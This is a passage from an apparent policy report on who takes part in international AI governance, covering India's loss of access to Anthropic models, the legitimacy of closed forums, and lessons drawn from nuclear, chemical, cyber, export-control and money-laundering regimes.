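The sample consisted of the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. A country normally counted as a participant only if it had itself endorsed the text, so membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough. The 118 countries were spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

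| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The choice of sample explains part of the result. The sample includes a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have joined all seven. It also leaves out regional efforts, such as the African Union's AI strategy. The advisory body proposed new UN institutions in the same report, so it had some reason to prefer a count that made existing arrangements look narrow. Only the Bletchley and Seoul declarations are mainly about frontier risks, so the figure measures exclusion from AI rule-making in general.

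The figure of 118 is also out of date. By late February 2026, 91 countries and organisations had joined the New Delhi declaration, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Only 75 countries had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives, so if at least 76 of the 91 were countries, at least one of the 118 has now joined the declaration. Nobody appears to have published a full recount.

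A newer partial count, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Gomez et al., 2026), suggests that the pattern persists where governments write binding text. Of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the Council of Europe convention, five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD countries. None was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

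### What outsiders lose

An excluded government may learn about a software flaw late. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the maintainers publish a fix that anyone can install, including in countries that no closed group has invited. But attackers can compare the fixed version with the old one to find the flaw. Organisations with advance notice have already protected themselves by then, while outsiders only begin installing the fix when attackers begin looking for the flaw. Other people's scans also don't protect software that a ministry wrote for its own use.

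Outsiders may also lack the models that find these flaws. The roughly 50 organisations that first received Anthropic's Mythos used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. A bank without access can wait for others to find the flaws in its systems, or use a weaker model.

Excluded countries also lose their say over standards, and this loss is the slowest. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that standards contain the assumptions of whoever writes them, while everyone else pays to adapt. Early choices can also become permanent even if they aren't the best. For example, the G7 might agree on a safety test that checks a model's refusals only in English and French. A model could pass and still help a criminal who asked in Hausa, and Nigeria would have had no chance to point this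 out.

Excluded governments might also choose different priorities. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how the African Union's strategy treats environmental damage and the erosion of African values as major categories of AI risk, which the EU's classification does not. In consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). So a more inclusive forum would probably spend less of its time on frontier security.

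Some of these governments want safety rules but distrust the people who would write them. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls in September to slow frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A limit on training new models would have little effect on Pakistan now, but could make it permanently dependent on countries that had already trained theirs.

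### India's experience in June 2026

India is not a member of the closed groups, but the G7 invites it to some sessions as a guest.

By May, Indian officials were worried about what attackers could do with a model like Mythos. Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software against Mythos in a secure environment, and Infosys wanted to develop fixes for its widely used banking software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had until then given access mostly to American and British organisations.

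On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, some of them Indian. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) reports that the Indian organisations worked in cyber security, telecommunications, banking and finance, and that officials said fewer than ten had access. The Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* lists 13 other countries whose organisations joined in this round. All 13 are rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries, but its regional pattern resembles the one in the UN's count.

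Ten days later, the American order against foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Indian developers and businesses lost the company's most advanced models overnight. India was Anthropic's second-largest market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. At Evian, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, DW reports. Britain's membership of the G7 and the Five Eyes therefore did not protect it from the restriction that also applied to India.

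Indian founders, investors and policy experts debated three responses, according to The Indian Express. India could build its own AI infrastructure, invest more in open-source models, or continue to rely on foreign ones. Each would leave it dependent on somebody:

- One proposal was for a $5 billion fund. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a single prominent model will cost $1 billion by 2027, so the money might pay for a few attempts, and India would still need foreign chips.
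- A downloaded open-source model keeps working whatever Washington decides. But India would rely on its foreign developers for the next version, which they might not release.
- Continuing with American models is the cheapest choice and gives Indian companies the best tools, as long as nobody withdraws them.

TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* describes a continuity problem for banks, telecoms companies and public agencies, which need to know that a system will still work next month. The United States withdrew its order, but there is no public sign that it promised India notice before issuing another.

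### What makes an international body legitimate?

These losses are an injustice only if outsiders have some claim to be consulted. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, offer a way to judge such claims. They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning it is justified in making rules and using penalties or rewards to secure compliance. People can be wrong about whether an institution has this right.

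Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler tests of legitimacy. Requiring the consent of every state would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies matters more, but a weak democracy often has little choice but to take part, and democratic governments tend to ignore the interests of foreigners. A worldwide democracy would need a worldwide political community, which does not exist.

Their own standard for legitimacy has several conditions. Democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. It must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights, or stray badly from its own procedures and aims. It must provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative. Outsiders must also be able to check whether it meets these conditions, and to challenge its goals and the terms of its accountability. An institution can fall short on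 one condition and still be legitimate, but its claim to legitimacy grows stronger with each condition it meets.

| Condition | G7 and Five Country Ministerial | UN Panel and Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Members consent; other democracies have no vote | Broad, but the United States opposed the Panel's appointments |
| No persistent serious injustice | No evidence of any | No evidence of any |
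| Benefits not available elsewhere | Plausible for sharing secrets, mostly invisible | Clear for shared assessments, doubtful for action |
| Keeps to its procedures and aims | Hard to check, because promises are vague | Mostly so far, but both bodies are new |
| Outsiders can judge it | Mainly through communiqués | Published reports; a Dialogue that people can watch remotely |
| Outsiders can challenge it | No formal route | Consultations, with more than 1,500 written submissions |

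The UN bodies are more open but achieve less. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) value the equal seat that the UN gives each country, but warn that the Dialogue could be "widely attended, diplomatically discussed and generally ignored in substance". They wanted it to end with a few named tasks, people responsible for them and a schedule for reporting back. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) find that civil society groups and academics gained more places at successive AI summits without gaining much say over the agenda or the outcome.

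A defender of the closed groups can object that the standard doesn't apply to them because they don't rule anyone. This is mostly true at present, and governments may talk in private without asking other countries. But if the G7 made access to American models depend on passing a test that its members had designed, an Indian bank would have to comply or go without the models. The group would then be making rules for outsiders and would need to give them a better justification.

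### Can results justify a closed group?

Another defence of a small group is that it may protect people who have no seat in it. Buchanan and Keohane's view allows this argument, because they value institutions mainly for their benefits and accept that a flawed institution may be legitimate when the alternatives are worse. The advisory body also calls selectivity understandable at an early stage, but argues that leaving countries out eventually defeats aims such as compatible rules and global safety.

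The evidence for this defence from 2026 is mixed. Britain's institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards, which could benefit people everywhere, whether or not their governments took part. The Five Eyes agencies made their June warning public. But the Five Country ministers kept the lessons of their AI exercises to themselves, and the trusted partners scheme would have benefited only those the United States trusted.

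The interests of members and outsiders can also conflict. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret so that they can use it to spy. Five governments might reasonably decide that a flaw in a foreign telephone network is more useful to them unrepaired, but that decision would leave the network's users unprotected.

Ministers in a closed group answer to their own voters, who may not mind that it is closed. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. They therefore want information to reach people outside the institution, and they treat a persistent refusal to provide it as a reason to presume the institution is illegitimate.

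They presume in favour of openness but allow exceptions, and some AI secrets clearly qualify. They argue that public discussion can correct the harm done by too much transparency, but discussion cannot help a hospital after someone has published an unrepaired flaw in its systems. This does not justify keeping the attendance list for Canada's meeting on 18 September secret. Ministers can withhold details of such flaws and still say who came, which subjects they discussed and what they promised.

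### Checking a meeting without a public record

A legislature can question its own minister even when it cannot see the minutes. Vague promises make this harder but still give legislators something to ask about. For example, the Sydney communiqué promised "timely access", so a British MP could ask how many frontier models the AI Security Institute has received before release since then. The answer would be a number and need not reveal any test results. The minister might still refuse on national security grounds, and the MP could then do little beyond asking for the reason.

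All five countries in the Five Country Ministerial also have committees of legislators who may see some classified material. These committees mainly oversee intelligence agencies, so a home secretary's conversation with foreign colleagues about access to a company's model may fall outside their remit. Committee members also cannot publicly repeat most of what they learn.

Freedom of information laws help less with international meetings than with domestic ones. The documents that Australia's parliament obtained on the Medicare breach were largely messages among Australian officials and with OpenAI. Canada's Access to Information Act forbids officials to release what a foreign government told them in confidence, unless that government consents or has already made it public. A Canadian who asked for the notes of the Sydney meeting might therefore receive her own minister's remarks with everyone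 else's blacked out. Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives an absolute exemption to information supplied by, or relating to, an intelligence agency.

Courts need a decision to review, and a communiqué without legal force rarely counts as one. They could review a later act, such as an order that cuts off a company's customers. But in the United States, the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, although constitutional claims remain possible. A hospital in Nairobi that lost access to a model would be even less likely to get a hearing than an American customer.

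Journalists have revealed more than any of these procedures have. The public knows about the trusted partners talks through unnamed diplomats, and about the restriction on Britain's institute because an official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Such reports depend on what sources choose to reveal, so they favour whoever wants a story out. But Buchanan and Keohane point out that when information is scattered, officials cannot predict which facts outsiders will combine, which gives them a reason to behave well. Nobody at the Sydney meeting could have known, for instance, that emails released in November would show what its host had not been told.

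Buchanan and Keohane suggest a division of labour in which independent groups and experts watch an institution and legislatures impose the penalties. For closed AI meetings, this works only within the member countries. Kenya's parliament, for example, cannot dismiss a G7 minister, even though Kenyan journalists can investigate a G7 meeting.

### Companies in the room

About a dozen technology executives attended the closed lunch at Evian, but most of the world's governments were not represented. Regulators in Peru, for example, cannot find out exactly what the companies asked for.

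The case for inviting developers is that they have information governments lack. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach a month before any Australian official did, and ministers who discuss such incidents without the developer may have to guess at what happened. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said on a panel in October that governments were not well placed to regulate such a fast-changing industry, according to Business Standard. She supported self-regulation, but with input from society and from the countries with the largest AI sectors, including India. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said on the same panel that testing and sharing the results should not be completely voluntary, and that his company had let outside evaluators review its data.

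The danger is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to shape the rules for their own benefit. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned of this in Montreal on 16 September. Dario Amodei had asked the US government to loosen antitrust law so that AI companies could coordinate on safety. Gomez called the request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of "trying to pull up the ladder behind them", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He wanted a wider range of people to set the rules. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the same day that calls to slow down came from leading companies that wanted to keep their lead.

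Antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back products, because customers then pay more for less. A safety exemption could let companies jointly delay a dangerous model that none would dare delay alone. It could also let them delay a harmless model that threatened their profits, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

Even a rule sincerely meant to improve safety can favour large companies. Suppose the required tests cost $20 million. That is 0.05 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, and 10 per cent for one that earns $200 million. Governments could exempt less capable models or pay for the tests themselves, but they are less likely to think of this if only the large company attends the meeting.

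Gomez and Lescure also have interests at stake. Gomez's company, Cohere, competes with the companies he criticised, and France wants its own AI industry to catch up. Their warning does not show that Amodei's proposal is unnecessary, because a rule that helps the leading companies may also prevent a disaster.

Ministers can get the facts from companies without letting them help write the rules. They could hear the executives first, decide without them, and publish what each company asked for. At Bletchley, Britain published the names of the companies in the smaller session. The Security Council heard Amodei and Altman in public, so anyone could compare their requests with Bengio's.

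Companies also make some decisions of this kind without ministers. Anthropic chose the organisations that would receive Mythos in June, after weeks of work with the US government and others. It declined to name the new recipients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Secrecy may protect them from attackers looking for systems with newly discovered flaws. But if Anthropic turns down a power company, the company has no parliament to complain to, and citizens of the countries left out cannot find out whether any organisation there applied.

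## What do earlier arms and technology controls show?

Outsiders complained about closed groups long before ministers discussed AI. In 1975, French diplomats hesitated to join a secret group of nuclear exporters because they feared other countries would see it as a "cartel" of nuclear haves. Governments have since used small groups to control sensitive exports and to counter nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and money laundering, usually while a broader body worked on the same problem.

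| Danger | Small group | Rivals inside it | Broader body | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments | Russia and China | Non-Proliferation Treaty, about 190 states | International inspectors, for treaty parties |
| Chemical weapons | Australia Group, 42 countries and the EU | Neither Russia nor China | Chemical Weapons Convention, 193 states | International inspectors |
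| Biological weapons | Australia Group | Neither Russia nor China | Biological Weapons Convention, nearly 190 states | Nobody |
| Cyber attacks | UN expert groups, up to 25 governments | United States, Russia and China | UN working groups open to all states | Nobody |
| Military and dual-use exports | Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries | Russia, but not China | No direct counterpart | Nobody |
| Money laundering | Financial Action Task Force, about 40 members | China; Russia suspended since 2023 | Nine regional bodies covering most other countries | Experts from other countries |

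### The nuclear suppliers and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian reactor that ran on American heavy water. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to build nuclear weapons, and France, a major nuclear exporter, had refused to sign it. The treaty required exporters of nuclear material and equipment to insist on safeguards, the inspections and accounting that would reveal a diversion to weapons, but it did not cover the know-how for building a plant.

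Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear suppliers over a large, publicised conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany.

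The other six were all Western allies, yet the Carnegie Endowment (2017) calls Soviet membership "a foregone conclusion". Moscow had co-sponsored the treaty and, like Washington, did not want more nuclear powers. If it had stayed outside the group, it could also have sold whatever the members refused to sell.

France was harder to recruit than the Soviet Union. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without it, so the French could set terms. They wanted decisions by consensus, confidential meetings and no effect on contracts they had already signed. Kissinger agreed to all three. French officials predicted that the result would be a least-common-denominator agreement, and George Vest, the American official in charge, replied that this was the nature of such activities.

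When the Nuclear Suppliers Group was being formed, Canada wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. France objected that this would impose the Non-Proliferation Treaty on countries that had rejected it, so the founders required safeguards only on what they supplied. They completed their guidelines in November 1975, listing the items that needed safeguards and promising "restraint" in supplying the most sensitive technology. George Vest, a US official, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing its own weapons.

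The guidelines have never been legally binding. Each government applies them through its own export controls, and no court or inspector checks whether it does. Secrecy also harmed the group's reputation. In 1977 the members agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publish the guidelines, mainly to calm poorer countries' fears of a "secret cartel". The State Department had been reluctant because publication would reveal how weak some of the rules were.

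The group then stopped meeting for more than a decade because members disagreed about what to do next. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices needed to run the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inverters have many civilian uses, and the founders had left dual-use goods off their list. The United States pressed other suppliers individually to block such sales, but members agreed on tougher common controls only after the 1990–91 Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. They also finally adopted the rule that Canada had wanted.

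In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that states without recognized nuclear-weapon status must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection before buying reactors or fuel. The United States wanted to sell both to India, and lobbied the smaller members that objected until the group reached consensus. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, but stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters could point to the additional inspections, while critics saw a powerful member changing the rules for a country whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. The National Security Archive agrees with the critics, writing that the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

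China joined in 2004. It then built more reactors in Pakistan, which also rejects the treaty, and argued that it had agreed to them before joining. Other members disputed this but could not stop it. China has since been the most prominent opponent of India's membership application. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says India and Pakistan have failed each time they applied because they are not in the treaty. Membership brought China under the common guidelines, at least for new contracts, and gave it a veto.

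The treaty provides checks that the suppliers lack. Parties without nuclear weapons must let IAEA inspectors account for their nuclear material. The inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. They did better in North Korea in 1992, when samples suggested that the government had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea later expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. UN sanctions did not reverse this. Governments had more than a decade between the inspectors' finding and the test, but they could not agree on a response that worked.

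Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in the 1960s. American security guarantees and the high cost of a weapons programme also held the number down, so nobody can say how much the suppliers or the inspectors contributed. But their work was complementary, because the suppliers made it harder to buy what a weapons programme needs, while the inspectors checked countries that had already bought nuclear technology for peaceful use.

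### The Australia Group and two weapons conventions

In the 1980s Iraq attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons made partly from chemicals that Western companies had sold openly. In 1985 Australia invited other exporting countries to compare their controls, and the resulting Australia Group has met in private ever since. It works by consensus, has no legal force and depends on Australia as its informal secretariat, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm.

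Members publish common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment, and each requires a licence to export anything on them. They also tell one another in confidence when they refuse a licence, so a suspicious buyer can't simply try the next country. Closed meetings suit this exchange because making a refusal public might reveal intelligence about the buyer or damage an innocent company.

The Australia Group's export control lists cannot stop a purchase within one country. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the sarin it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 from chemicals it could buy at home, although Japan was a founding member of the group.

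The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its parties to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. By July 2023, with the convention's inspectors watching, the parties had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly Russian and American. An exporters' group without Russia could not have achieved this, because Russia had to agree to give up its own weapons and let foreigners watch their destruction.

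The convention has also had failures. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but the inspectors' organisation later concluded that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons again. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. A party that suspects another of cheating may demand an inspection at short notice, but none ever has.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history while a party to it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme but might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could make the same two arguments, because testing a model for dangerous skills looks much like ordinary research, and inspectors would see valuable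 secrets.

Iran, India and other developing countries complained for years that the Australia Group worked like a cartel. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention promise their parties wide trade in chemicals, biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes. The critics asked why a country that had renounced these weapons, and had accepted inspections under the chemical convention, should still need permission from a club of rich exporters to buy a fermenter.

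Members reply that the same conventions forbid them to help anyone make such weapons, so they must check what they sell. They say a licence requirement is not a ban and they refuse few applications. Anyone can read the lists, and countries outside the group can adopt them. This is a reasonable defence of having controls, but outsiders still have no vote on the lists, so the complaint about who decides remains.

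According to SIPRI, some countries that had worried about losing access to technology, including India and Mexico, later joined one or more of the supplier groups. India entered the Australia Group in 2018. China applied to the group in the 2000s, but its application stalled over members' concerns about its exports, and its interest declined. A supplier group can therefore win over some critics by admitting them, but this did not happen with China, the most important critic.

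### The UN's two cyber forums

Cyber security is the closest comparison, because the UN assigned it to both a small closed group and a forum open to all states. The United States, Russia and China took part in both, and both worked by consensus.

The UN convened six closed Groups of Governmental Experts, starting in 2004, each with 15 to 25 experts from different governments. Their best-known report, in July 2015, proposed eleven voluntary rules for how states should behave in cyberspace, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Five months later, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. A Russian expert had approved the rule, but nobody could impose a penalty for breaking it.

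The next group of 25 experts failed to reach agreement in June 2017. *Back to Square One?*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, reports that Russia, China and Cuba opposed text on how the laws of war, the right of self-defence and countermeasures (limited responses to another state's illegal act) apply to cyber operations. Michele Markoff, the American expert, rejected the draft in her *Explanation of Position* (2017), saying it did not adequately address these questions.

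*The Year in Review*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives two explanations for the failure. The first is that the experts had agreed on about 95 per cent of the report when Cuba refused at the last moment. The second is that American, Russian and Chinese views of conflict in cyberspace made failure inevitable. Different participants might have saved the report if the first explanation is correct, but meeting in private could not have helped if the second is. The second is more convincing because Russia and China shared Cuba's objections.

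In 2018 the General Assembly set up both a broad forum and a small one. Russia led the effort to create an Open-Ended Working Group, which any state could join, while the United States backed another group of 25 experts. Russia probably expected more sympathy for its views in a large meeting, and the United States probably expected better results from a small one.

The working group met mainly in public and finished first. All 68 participating states supported its report in March 2021, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2021). ICT4Peace's *Incremental Progress or Circular Motion?* explains that the states reached agreement only by dividing the text in two. They all approved one part, and the chair published the disputed material separately as a summary. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* calls the approved part somewhat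 sparse on international law.

The experts met behind closed doors and delivered their own consensus report on 28 May. They went further on the disputed law by acknowledging that the laws of war apply to cyber operations during armed conflict, but added that this did not legitimise or encourage conflict. They also explained in more detail what each of the eleven rules required.

This is some evidence that a small closed group can produce a more precise text than an open one, even with rivals present. But it is only one pair of reports, and the experts finished two months later, when they knew what the wider group had accepted. The foreword to their published report, United Nations (2021), describes the two processes as complementary. The small groups' own record is a stronger reason for caution. Their size, secrecy and main rivals were much the same in 2015, 2017 and 2021, but they reached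 agreement in 2015 and 2021 and failed in 2017. The format therefore cannot explain the failure, and political conditions probably mattered more.

In July 2025 a second open working group agreed to make the UN's cyber talks permanent. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that the new body opened with an argument in March 2026. Russia disputed how the body's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had been nominated. López wanted to choose the leaders of two smaller technical groups. The EU, Japan, Egypt, Nigeria and others supported her, while Russia, China, Iran, Belarus, Cuba and Nicaragua insisted that every appointment needed consensus.

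The UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027 at its first full session in July. But governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Any single government could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the excluded applicants run networks or respond to attacks. A similar rule in an AI forum could keep out the company whose agent caused an incident, or the researchers who investigated it.

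EU Cyber Direct also points out that the earlier working groups produced agreements partly because they were about to expire. A permanent body can take up new subjects, including AI, but delegates can always postpone a dispute until next year. The two technical groups were due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. López also co-chairs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so she could connect the two subjects.

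The most useful product of these talks for AI may be the modest directory of official contacts that governments have created for cyber incidents. The new body could make it work in a crisis. Rivals can use the directory without resolving their legal disputes over when a cyber attack justifies a military response. The incident channel that the United States and China are discussing would have the same advantage.

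### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded a Cold War group through which Western allies kept military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its founders invited Russia to join because they wanted to help it enter the world market in high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Members agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods, and each decides for itself whether to allow an export. No member can veto another's sale, as allies could in the old group.

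Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement update its control list by consensus. The process was slow even when members were on better terms, and adding a technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has also vetoed several major additions.

Other members cannot easily remove Russia, because the arrangement has no ready procedure for expelling a member and Russia would have to agree to any consensus decision. Russia stays partly to keep the others from turning the arrangement against it, according to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls.

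Members with similar views have therefore worked around the veto by adopting nearly identical controls under their own laws. France restricted exports of quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology in February 2024, and Britain followed in March. In September 2025, the European Commission added quantum technology, chip-making equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU's own control list, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports.

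This is an informal version of a closed like-minded group, and it has given allies controls they could not get through Wassenaar. But companies must follow several lists that may not match, and a buyer can look for the country with the weakest one. Other countries may also see a control adopted only by American allies as a tool of economic rivalry, whereas they may see one that Wassenaar members agreed with Russia as a shared security measure. SIPRI warns that both the United States and China now use export controls for bargaining and retaliation, which weakens trust in all such controls.

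The Wassenaar Arrangement still has some use despite Russia's veto. Members discussed controls on quantum computers and semiconductors there before adopting them nationally, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that all four main supplier groups, including the one for missiles, still made small updates to their lists in 2025. A broad forum can apparently help governments prepare a rule even when one member prevents them from adopting it together. But American support has also weakened. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff from travelling to Wassenaar meetings.

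Wassenaar also shows how hard it is to write a control for dual-use software. In 2013 members added tools for "intrusion software" to the control list, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers protested that they used similar code to find and report flaws. Under a draft American rule, some would have needed a licence to send details of a flaw to a colleague abroad. Members rewrote the control in 2017 to protect this work. A control on AI models that find software flaws would be hard to write for the same reason.

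### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has had more influence over non-members than any other small group. The G7 countries and the European Commission founded it in 1989 with eight other governments to stop criminals from laundering drug money. Its standards now also cover terrorist financing. They are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, most through regional bodies modelled on the FATF.

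The FATF enforces its standards by having countries review one another. A team of about five legal, financial and police experts from other countries studies the reviewed country's laws and records, then visits for about ten working days. The team checks whether the rules exist and whether they work in practice. After at least 27 more weeks of drafting and argument, all the members discuss the report and settle its final wording (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*).

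A country with serious weaknesses may go on a public "grey list" while it works to correct them. If it fails to cooperate, the FATF can move it to a "black list" and ask governments to restrict business with it. The FATF updates the lists three times a year. Banks often check payments involving grey-listed countries more closely or end business relationships there because they fear trouble with their own regulators, even though the FATF doesn't order anyone to avoid those countries.

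Studies disagree about how much gray-listing harms a country's economy. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that listing reduced foreign capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Earlier studies they reviewed reported some smaller effects and some null results. One study of tax havens found little systematic effect, while another found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments.

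Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of official grey-listing from that of what investors had already learned during the review. They used data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They estimated that listing reduced inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, the loss would be $325 million to $650 million a quarter, compared with about $1.9 billion on Kida and Paetzold's estimate.

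The results differ partly because the newer study deliberately measures a narrower effect, but they also depend heavily on the sample and the statistical method. Banks may care less about the list than many people assume, since they can buy detailed risk reports on individual customers. Listing probably reduces inflows, but it is uncertain by how much.

Governments may change their laws even if they overestimate the damage from being listed. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing led significantly more states to criminalize terrorist financing. This finding does not show whether the new laws reduce crime. Lagarda and Verastegui measured legal financial flows, not money laundering, and warn that some money may have moved to informal channels or cryptocurrencies that their data miss. They also cite research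 arguing that listing can trap poorer countries in superficial compliance, at real economic cost.

The FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never a G7 country. It suspended Russia in 2023, which the Wassenaar members have not managed to do. Poorer countries still have to meet standards that a richer group wrote, and they suffer most from a listing, so the FATF's influence does not show that it is legitimate.

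The FATF's influence comes more from the financial system than from its small size or closed meetings. Almost every country needs banks in New York, London or Frankfurt to handle its payments. Those banks are legally required to check for money laundering and can act on an FATF listing without a vote by governments. Banks also protect themselves by avoiding listed countries, so governments are less tempted to leave enforcement to one another.

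### Where frontier AI differs

Supplier groups are useful only if a buyer needs the suppliers again. A country that wants to enrich uranium needs a large plant, special materials and spare parts, so exporters have several chances to refuse. A thief who has copied a model's weights needs none of these. If a company has published the weights, anyone may already have downloaded them, and export controls cannot recover those copies.

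Pathogens are a closer comparison to AI model weights than uranium is, because a laboratory can grow a large supply from a small sample. The Australia Group's controls therefore work best before a buyer gets a first sample. For frontier AI, this favours protecting weights and testing models before release over controlling copies afterwards. Governments can apply supplier controls more directly to advanced chips, which are physical, come from few factories and wear out. But a shortage of chips does not stop someone from running a smaller model that already exists.

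Private companies also lead AI development more than they ever led nuclear weapons development. States owned the bombs and most of the secrets, so inspectors negotiated with governments. An AI inspector would need access to the computers of a company such as OpenAI, probably under the law of the country where the company operates. The FATF is a better guide than the Nuclear Suppliers Group because its members turned its standards into legal duties for private banks, then reviewed whether each other's regulators enforced them. Governments could review each other's AI regulators in the same way, but they would first need standards precise enough to review against, which took the FATF years to develop.

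The FATF's grey list puts pressure on countries because they need banks, and banks react to the list because they have legal duties of their own. In an AI version, cloud providers might play a similar role if the law required them to check which foreign customers were training powerful models. But such a list would put little pressure on the United States, which is home to the largest providers, or on China, which has its own.

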